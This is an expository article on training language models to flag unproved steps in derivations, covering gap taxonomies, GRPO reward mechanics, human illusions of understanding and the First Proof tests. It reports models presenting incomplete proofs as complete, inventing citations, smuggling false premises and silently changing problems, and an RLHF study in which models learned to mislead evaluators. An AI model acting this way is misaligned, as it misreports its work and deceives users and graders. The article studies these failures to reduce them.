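# Training language models to flag unresolved reasoning steps

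## What an unresolved reasoning step is and how it can be flagged

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a *token*). People use such models to prove theorems, write software and work through scientific problems, and the reply is usually an argument in which each line should follow from earlier ones. Sometimes the model writes a claim without any reasoning that leads to it from the premises, often with a phrase such as "by a standard argument" where the reasoning should be. Researchers are asking whether training can get a model to mark such a step as unproved. They mostly study this in mathematics and code, where someone can establish whether a step is missing.

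A *derivation* is a sequence of steps meant to establish a conclusion from stated premises. A *gap*, or unresolved step, is a step that the conclusion depends on but that the text neither proves nor supports with an applicable source. An unproved remark is not a gap if nothing depends on it. An *essential claim* is one without which the conclusion no longer follows. *Covering* a gap means replacing the missing step with text that makes the derivation look complete. A *flag* is an explicit statement that a particular step is unproved, placed where the reader will see it. A general warning that the answer may contain mistakes is not a flag because it doesn't identify a step, and neither is a doubt in scratch work that the reader never opens.

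### One phrase over a true step and a false one

Some primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4: 3, 7, 11, 19, 23 and so on. They have the form 4k+3, and there are infinitely many of them. The proof, which Conrad, in *Square Patterns and Infinitely Many Primes*, gives as a variation on Euclid's, takes any finite list p₁, …, pᵣ of such primes and produces another one. It starts from the number N = 4p₁p₂⋯pᵣ − 1. Written out completely, it goes on like this:

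> N is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Every odd prime has the form 4k+1 or 4k+3. The product of two numbers of the form 4k+1 has the same form, because (4a+1)(4b+1) = 4(4ab+a+b) + 1. So if every prime factor of N had the form 4k+1, N would also have that form, but it does not. N therefore has a prime factor p of the form 4k+3. Each pᵢ divides N + 1 and so cannot divide N, which means p is not on the list.

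With the list 3, 7, 11 the recipe gives N = 923 = 13 · 71. The factor 13 has the wrong form and 71 has the right one, which is all the argument promises. Here is the same proof with its middle covered:

> N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. By a standard residue argument, N has a prime factor p of the form 4k+3. No pᵢ divides N, so p is not on the list.

And with the middle flagged:

> N leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. I have not proved that N has a prime factor p of the form 4k+3, and the conclusion depends on it. If such a p exists, it is not on the list, because no pᵢ divides N.

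The covered version does little harm here, because a fairly standard residue argument does exist and a reader who knows some arithmetic with remainders can supply it. But suppose someone tries to prove that infinitely many primes have the form 4k+1 by setting N = 4p₁p₂⋯pᵣ + 1 and writing that "by a standard residue argument, N has a prime factor of the form 4k+1". This claim is false. Coombes gives a counterexample in *Does Euclid's Proof Give Infinitely Many Primes of the Form 4k+1?*: if the list of primes contains only 5, then N = 4 · 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 · 7, and both factors have the form 4k+3. The argument fails because the product of two numbers of the form 4k+3 has the form 4k+1, since (4a+3)(4b+3) = 4(4ab+3a+3b+2) + 1. N can therefore have the form 4k+1 without having a prime factor of that form.

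The theorem is still true. Conrad proves it using a different number, (2p₁p₂⋯pᵣ)² + 1, and the fact that an odd prime that divides a number of the form x² + 1 must have the form 4k+1. For the list containing only 5, this number is 101, which is prime and has the form 4k+1. So a grader who checks only whether the final statement is correct would pass both covered proofs.

The sentence that covers the gap is the same in both cases except for one digit, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the gap is easy or impossible to fill. A flag would have been accurate in both cases, and the reader would have known which line to test with small numbers.

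### Omissions that experts accept

If every unproved step counted as a gap, almost every published proof would be full of gaps. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition, from about a century ago, of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov adds that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written that way.

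It is hard to say what should replace Hilbert's standard. Hamami goes through the obvious candidates in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. If a gap is any step given without a formal derivation, then ordinary proofs that mathematicians regard as complete have gaps everywhere. If a gap is a step for which no formal derivation is possible, then someone could state the prime number theorem, offer the axioms as its entire proof, and leave no gap, because a formal derivation does exist. A compromise is to require that the formal derivation be routine to supply, but turning an ordinary proof into a formal one is almost never routine.

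A classification by the philosopher Don Fallis, which Hamami quotes, is more useful here. It sorts gaps by what the writer has in mind. In an *enthymematic* gap, the writer has the whole sequence of steps but leaves some out, usually because readers can fill them in. In an *inferential* gap, the sequence the writer has in mind is not a proof. In an *untraversed* gap, the writer never tried to check directly that each step follows. For example, "By a standard residue argument" leaves an enthymematic gap when a number theorist writes it about 4k+3, and an inferential gap when a careless student writes it about 4k+1. If the writer is repeating a phrase that usually appears at that point in such proofs, the gap is untraversed even if the claim is true.

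Journals rely on this sort of judgement all the time. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, and more than 100 referee reports and other correspondence. Mathematicians broadly agree that a written proof should leave out routine steps, since including every detail makes it harder to follow, but they agree less on which steps are routine. The mathematician Ralph Boas joked that a claim John von Neumann called obvious might take a genius three months to prove. Errors survive in the omitted steps, and one interviewee told Greiffenhagen that "the natural type of mistake is a gap". In the best-known case, Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem and sent Wiles many questions that he could answer easily. Then one question, which had looked like all the others, exposed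 a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he sat through Wiles's lectures on the same material.

The line between a gap and an acceptable omission depends on what the reader already knows and can reconstruct. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement over whether it was a valid proof; applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure ones did. But in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found strong agreement on the typical ones. The disputes concerned a visual proof and a computer-assisted one, which the respondents themselves regarded as unusual. The line seems stable enough to grade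 against in ordinary cases, though unusual ones remain contested.

Readers should trust a model's skipped steps less than a number theorist's, because they cannot assume that the model has done the work. Some grading rules reflect this. The instructions for judging completeness in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) allow skipping a step that follows without much reasoning, but if a model calls a step trivial after being told not to, the grader must treat it as not knowing how to derive that step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step proof checking, requires human annotators who see "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" to confirm that the new case meets the assumptions of the old one and that the old reasoning carries over, which is where the false 4k+1 proof fails.

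Other rubrics grade by severity. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but details are missing, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, reserves the word "gap" for a key, non-trivial step left unproved. Its example shows that a gap can look natural. Asked to prove that a group with 396 elements is not simple, the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 added up the elements in certain subgroups, reached 593, and declared a contradiction. This count is valid only if the subgroups do not overlap. The model did not prove that they don't, which was a difficult and central part of the problem.

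### How a model learns to write derivations

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a base model that DeepSeek pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Such text presumably includes many proofs in which "it is easy to see" stands for work that the author did elsewhere. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a later stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. Answers written by people often leave out explicit reflection and verification, according to the same paper's supplement. Either stage could teach a model to use phrases like "it is easy to see" without doing the work they stand for.

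In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts, a program or a second model scores each one with a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. Nobody has to supply an ideal answer. Developers usually let the model write at length before it answers, and this working text is called its *chain of thought*. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model puts its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another so that software can separate them.

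DeepSeek trained that model with *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference version of itself. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from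 each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in this example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

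*Range-GRPO* explains that GRPO applies an answer's advantage equally to every token in it, so a phrase that covers a gap in a right answer gets the same +1.73 as the correct calculation beside it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the accuracy reward for mathematics depended only on the final answer, which can also reward bluffing. A complete solution and one with a covered gap therefore got the same accuracy reward if they reached the same number. The first model DeepSeek trained this way still improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition whose answers are all numbers. A proof often has no number to check, so the reward has to come from a grader that reads the argument.

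### Why a gap reaches the reader without a flag

Suppose a model gives the false 4k+1 proof with its covering phrase. The model may not have noticed the gap, in which case its chain of thought continues past the bad step without comment. It may have written "but 21 = 3 · 7, so this needs another idea" in its chain of thought but left this doubt out of its answer, so the reader may never see it. Or it may have written the same doubt and then stated in its answer that the proof is complete and rigorous. Here, a model has "noticed" a gap if its own text identifies the problem or if it rejects the step when asked about it.

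These failures call for different remedies. A model that misses the gap needs to get better at checking. A model that expresses doubt only in its working text has already done the checking, but needs to learn to report the doubt in its answer. If a model claims its reasoning is complete when its own working shows otherwise, the remedy should focus on the reward, since training may have encouraged the claim.

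When a model presents a flawed proof as correct, it is hard to tell whether it missed the flaw or noticed it and claimed success anyway. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tends to call it correct even when a separate *verifier*, a model trained to find faults, easily finds flaws. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a very simple formal language, used a program to locate the faulty inferences, and asked the models to judge the same inferences shown alone. The models often rejected steps they had written themselves. Failing to notice a gap while writing therefore doesn't mean that a model is unable to recognize it, and training may be able to build on that ability.

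### Counting flags

For any step, or any whole proof, there are four possible outcomes. The blog post *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* has a small set of counts for o3-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, which had to report when its own proof had failed. They show how the bookkeeping works:

| | Model flags a problem | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | correct flag: 5 | missed gap: 6 |
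| There is no gap | false alarm: 0 | correct silence: 1 |

A *false alarm* is a flag on a step that is justified. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 5 out of 5. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the model flags, here 5 out of 11, or 45%. The post reverses these labels and calls an unreported failure a "false positive", so what counts as positive depends on the source. The perfect precision means little here because only one of the twelve proofs was sound, which gave the model only one chance to raise a false alarm.

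Precision or recall alone is easy to maximise. A model can get perfect recall by flagging every line, which is useless to a reader, or excellent precision by flagging only its most glaring omission. Even when both are reported, it matters what they count and which proofs were tested. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, tested a detector for unsupported essential claims on eight proofs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and report precision of 5/5 and recall of 4/8. The precision figure counts flagged sentences, two of them in the same proof, while the recall figure counts proofs. All eight proofs contained an unsupported essential claim, so the test could not show whether the detector would wrongly flag a sound proof.

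A model can flag steps by degree, attaching to each a probability that it is justified. The model's *calibration* is how closely these probabilities match the rate at which its steps are justified. To measure it, one sorts the steps into bins by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of steps in each bin that have no gap. If a model gives 200 steps a 95% chance of being justified and 150 of them are, the bin is off by 20 percentage points. The average of these differences over all bins, weighted by the number of steps in each, is the *expected calibration error*. Arkoudas and Batzoglou computed it for a task in which models fill in missing parts of equational proofs, and found that many models were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. Good calibration alone is not enough to locate a gap. If 80% of a model's steps are sound and it writes "80%" beside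 every one of its steps, its calibration error is zero, but the reader can't tell which steps to check.

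## Why fluent explanations seem complete to people

Readers who can't tell whether a gap in an explanation is easy or impossible to fill often don't notice the gap at all. People also overrate their own explanations until they have to write them out. Both tendencies matter for training, because some of a language model's reward comes from people's judgements of its answers.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

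Most people believe they know how a zipper works, but many discover they don't when they try to write out an explanation. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the items.

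Rozenblit and Keil found no drop for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives, according to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. General overconfidence would have produced a similar drop for every kind of knowledge. Someone who can't recall a national capital notices that no name comes, but people get no such signal when they don't understand a mechanism. They can picture a zipper's slider and teeth and know what a zipper is for, and can mistake this for knowing how it works. Everyday language may encourage the mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants instructions for pairing it, not an account of radio waves. A proof is probably more like the zipper than the capital, since a reader can recognise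 all its parts without knowing why one line follows from another.

How much people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate and explain a zipper and a hand pump. Some got the original instruction to rate their understanding in general, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. With the more specific instruction, the drop was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller, and for the pump the illusion disappeared. So part of the original effect seems to come from people rating one kind of knowledge before the explanation and another after.

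In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one device and then re-rate their understanding of all six devices on a list. Ratings fell even for the devices that people hadn't been asked to explain. In a second experiment, with 327 participants, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, but by only 0.10 standard deviations, half the drop of roughly 0.2 among people who explained a device. A third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions, and trying to explain one thing still lowered ratings for the others.

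A person who fails to explain a zipper and then feels less sure about snow has lost some general confidence. This doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which explaining shows people the specific gap in their knowledge. The loss of confidence is closer to a general warning than to a flag on a specific step. However, the experiments measured ratings, and some participants may well have found the exact part they couldn't explain.

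### Wording that adds nothing

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A reasonable explanation is that they have trouble seeing the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. A circular one is that people "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which repeats the finding. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of 18 psychological phenomena, including this one, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, the added neuroscience was a remark that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

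The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. A circular explanation gives no reason for what it claims to explain, and the jargon partly hid this from the non-experts.

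*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant sentence again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the experts were not detectably better than anyone else at separating good explanations from circular ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and even some experts with years in academia gave the circular ones a 2 or a 3. Expertise seems to have protected people against the irrelevant sentence without making them much better at noticing that the reason was missing. The second result is more worrying for anyone hoping that expert raters will catch covered gaps.

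The effect of the jargon itself is probably small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, which found a mild but statistically solid effect among laypeople. Other versions have held up less well:

- Brain images were supposed to make explanations more persuasive, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate that finding.
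- Jargon from a more basic science, such as irrelevant chemistry in a biological explanation, was supposed to help as well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments and suggest that the effect may be changing over time.

Väth and colleagues had 887 students in their own lectures each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the average for the circular one.

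Mathematics can also make a text more impressive without adding to its content. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence announcing an equation for "sequential effects" to one abstract, chosen at random. Neither paper was about such effects. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

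| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is about 0.22 standard deviations. The equation did not sway people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson says the same of people with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them, too few to show that. Experience of reading research did not help, since the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, were swayed at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training makes the difference, though he did not test this separately.

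A phrase that covers a missing step is harder to notice than a nonsense equation. The equation had no connection with the abstract around it, so anyone who could read it had a chance of spotting the problem, but "by a standard residue argument" makes perfect sense in a proof about remainders. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred longer explanations and explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained. The covering phrase resembles this kind of padding. The experiments did not use proofs, so we can only guess how far their results apply to a trained mathematician reading one.

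### When raters supply the reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those judgements, and the first model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common form of reward model gives each answer a number r and predicts people's choices by the rule

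P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose raters see two versions of the false 4k+1 proof, one that hides the gap and one that flags it, and 70% prefer the version that hides it. The rule fits this best when that version scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whatever the raters' reasons, so training pushes the model towards hiding the gap just as it would if that version were the better proof. If the raters instead notice the gap and 70% prefer the flagged version, the difference becomes −0.85 and training pushes the model towards flagging. What the model learns therefore depends on what raters can notice in the time they have.

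*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this with two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and had to argue for its choice between two answers. The other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. The study compared each model's output before and after RLHF.

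After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their output, though its correctness barely improved. For the question-answering model trained on general human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. For programs, the same figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the answers and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

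The evaluators' comments suggest what training changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which people caught easily. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, which included economic statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the few simple tests that people tend to write. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not for human approval, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators relied on a handful of simple tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

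Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may account for much of the result. During training, the question-answering model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story, usually too little to determine the answer, and the reward model scored its arguments without seeing the story at all. The model could therefore do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the question-answering setups and used a newer model that could take in whole stories, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment. The original team replied that training pipelines often cut off long inputs, and that human judges short of time can't check a long article either.

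The critics seem right that the question-answering results are weak evidence about RLHF in general. The results still support a narrower conclusion, that a model trained against a judge who can't check its claims may learn to look right instead of being right. A rater with ten minutes to check a long proof is in a similar position to that judge.

Users of a finished model are in much the same position as the raters. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanation. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the answers' accuracy. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026),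 246 people could use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points better than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

Both results concern confidence in answers, which is not quite the same as a person's sense of having understood an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to AI will enlarge the illusion of explanatory depth, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know, or a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay's argument is plausible but is not an experimental finding.

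### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme when asked. The paper's title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

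In tests, seven models, all now superseded, correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias about 94% of the time. Even with concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example under given constraints, or edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The models' failures on the Potemkin tests don't closely match the illusion of explanatory depth in people. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding highly and then struggled to explain, whereas the models explained concepts well but failed to use them. People were also well calibrated about their knowledge of procedures, while the models failed at applying concepts. Finally, the illusion is a fall in self-ratings, but the Potemkin tests scored what models could do without collecting self-ratings.

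The illusion is easier to find in the person reading a definition. Someone who defines a rhyme scheme correctly can nearly always recognise a rhyme, so a teacher who hears the definition can reasonably skip asking them to identify one. Mancoridis and colleagues mainly argue that exams written for people rely on this kind of inference, which is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. The same caution applies to derivations. When a model states a theorem correctly, this is weaker evidence that it has checked the theorem's conditions than when a number theorist does so.

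There is little evidence on whether explaining something exposes a model's gaps to the model, and most of it suggests that it doesn't. GPT-4o gave a correct definition but still chose the wrong word, though it identified the mistake when asked directly. Similarly, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models often rejected faulty proof steps on a second look. In both cases, a separate question about a specific piece of text was better at exposing errors than writing the text was.

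Neither study measured a model's confidence before and after it wrote an explanation, as the human experiments did with people. A proper version would have a model estimate its chance of proving a statement, write the proof, and estimate again. It would then compare the drop in confidence for proofs with gaps and proofs without. It would also need a control in which the model copies out unrelated text between the two estimates, because in people that alone produced half the drop.

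## How models present proofs they cannot finish

To study what a model writes when it can't finish a proof, researchers need problems that are too hard for it to solve and whose answers it can't look up, such as those from the First Proof project. Eleven mathematicians started the project in February 2026 to test how well AI systems do research mathematics, and it has since run three batches of ten problems each. The systems now solve most of the problems, but they still rarely flag their failures.

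### The first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the contributors' research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, small results that a larger proof depends on. The contributors had already proved each answer in about five pages or less but had not put the proofs online. They posted the answers in encrypted form, and anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers were revealed.

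The team also gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, two of the strongest public systems of the time. In the prompt, they told the model that the question had an answer and asked for a "rigorous and complete" solution, written to the standards of published mathematics. The prompt did not include instructions for what to do if the model got stuck.

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth problem, thought the model's solution was better than her own, though she found its main idea in a paper the model hadn't cited.

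For every problem, at least one model gave a confident proof, but not every model did. Daniel Spielman had asked whether a certain constant exists for all graphs. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer, but correctly proved that the constant, if it exists, is at most 1/2. Gemini claimed a full proof but gave only some correct statements and a very vague account of how to finish. In some runs on Paul Nelson's question, the model noted that it had solved a weaker problem than the one he had set. These models could therefore report that they had fallen short, even under a prompt that didn't invite it, but they seldom did.

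*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Howlett called most of the outside submissions "very convincing nonsense".

### Four ways of covering a gap

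The mathematicians who set the questions wrote short analyses of the best attempts. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the failures into four types.

Some models invented their sources. When Andrew Blumberg asked for a characterisation in algebraic topology, several runs attributed nonexistent lemmas to a real paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. One run made up a paper and credited the result to it.

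In other proofs, models stated an essential claim as if it were well known, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call *premise smuggling*. Nelson traced the error in the best attempt at his question to what the model called a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which includes a condition that never holds.

A model can also change the problem without flagging the change. Lauren Williams wanted a random process whose long-run behaviour matches a formula built from certain polynomials, and she ruled out processes that use those polynomials to define their moves. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method that breaks this condition because it uses the target formula to define the moves. Other runs replaced her polynomials with better-known relatives that already had a published solution. Such a derivation can be sound throughout and still lack the step that leads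 from the problem the model solved to the one Williams set.

In the fourth type, the local steps are right but the proof doesn't show that they fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. Both of the best attempts correctly smoothed it near each corner. One attempt then assumed that the edges and corners have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. In the other, smoothing the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the step for the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap because neither proof discussed whether its local choices were compatible, but he still had to read carefully to find it.

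The four types are useful, but some cases don't fit neatly into one. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee count the Howe-vector claim as an invented citation, but Nelson's comments mention no paper or author, so it looks more like an unproved premise. They also say that the models never admitted ignorance, although ChatGPT did in its answer to Spielman.

Several attempts trailed off without finishing the proof, which is not classified as a separate type. Nikhil Srivastava asked for a proof of an inequality between polynomials. One attempt spent three pages on standard facts, made a false claim, and then asserted that a residue calculation would finish the proof, without doing the calculation. Srivastava explains that the strategy could not have worked because the inequality compares a combined polynomial with the two polynomials it was made from, and the attempt never used the necessary information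 about those two.

### A false claim presented as a fundamental result

Martin Hairer's question about the Φ⁴₃ measure shows how much one unproved sentence can hide. The measure, written μ, is a probability distribution over fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Adding a fixed smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to every field gives a shifted distribution μ′. Hairer asked whether μ and μ′ are *equivalent*, meaning that they give probability zero to exactly the same events.

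Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove that μ and μ′ are *mutually singular*, which means that some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. They construct such an event from a quantity that shrinks to zero for fields drawn from μ, but not after those fields are shifted.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee put the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model than those the First Proof team had used. In one run it wrote that μ is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a much simpler distribution, and added: "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." It gave no citation and no derivation. From that premise the wrong answer follows in a few lines. Write ν for the free field and ν′ for its shifted version:

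> 1. μ is equivalent to ν (the "fundamental result").
> 2. ν is equivalent to ν′, by the Cameron–Martin theorem, because ψ is smooth.
> 3. μ′ is equivalent to ν′, because shifting both sides of line 1 preserves equivalence.
> 4. Therefore μ is equivalent to ν, which is equivalent to ν′, which is equivalent to μ′.

Lines 2 to 4 are fine, and line 2 uses a real theorem correctly. Line 1 is false because, as Hairer explains, the measure and the free field are mutually singular in three dimensions. It would be true in two dimensions, where the corresponding measure is equivalent to the free field, much as "by a standard residue argument" is true for primes of the form 4k+3 and false for 4k+1. Line 1 also contains the entire difficulty of the problem, since anyone who grants it only has to apply a textbook theorem, yet it is the one line given without an argument.

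Hairer saw the same false premise in the team's tests of stronger models, though his comments don't record how those models worded it.

### Searching for the telltale phrases

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested their detector on eight attempted proofs, which cover three of the ten questions. The detector first picks out every sentence that contains a phrase such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known" or "clearly". It then sends each sentence, with about 300 characters of context, to a second model, which confirms a problem only if the sentence makes an essential, non-trivial claim and the passage contains no proof or citation for it.

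The detector's first stage picked out six sentences, and the second confirmed five. All five flags were correct, which gave the detector perfect precision. The sixth sentence used "well-known" to describe an elementary fact, but the second model never evaluated it because a formatting error crashed the program. It was the only one of the six that looked harmless, so the perfect score leaves out the one case that could have produced a false alarm.

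The detector missed four of the eight proofs because no telltale phrase marked their gaps. In one run on Hairer's question, the model expanded powers of a shifted field by the rules of ordinary algebra. The expansion is invalid because fields of this kind need correction terms, and the shift changes those terms. In a run on Nelson's question, the model applied a real theorem to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem doesn't cover, although the question was about that factor. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that checking the conditions of every named theorem would have caught three of the four.

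A search for phrases would also be a poor training signal. A model that loses reward for writing "by a standard argument" could presumably learn to drop the phrase but leave the gap in the proof, producing proofs like the four missed ones.

Proofs can fail even when their sources are real, so giving the model access to the literature, which many people propose as a fix for failures like these, may help with invented sources but may not be enough. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed no fabrication among the 22 citations in the eight proofs, though six were inconclusive, and the proofs still failed. In Hairer's case, a very short sketch of his proof had been on his homepage for some time. ChatGPT's answer simply quoted this real and relevant source and covered the gap by wrongly describing it as containing a detailed proof.

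Eight proofs by a mid-tier model can't show how common any of this is. One person judged by hand which claims were unproved, and the three questions were chosen from those whose post-mortems had already found invented sources or premises slipped in without proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that stronger models may tend to invent citations where weaker ones use rhetoric. The post-mortems give this little support, since they report invented sources for one question and false premises for at least three.

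### Careful about the easy parts

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence on strong systems than the first batch, in which participants tested their own systems and nobody formally graded the results. This time the researchers ran every test themselves, on new problems with known proofs of at most eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then graded 39 anonymous solutions, with at least two referees for each.

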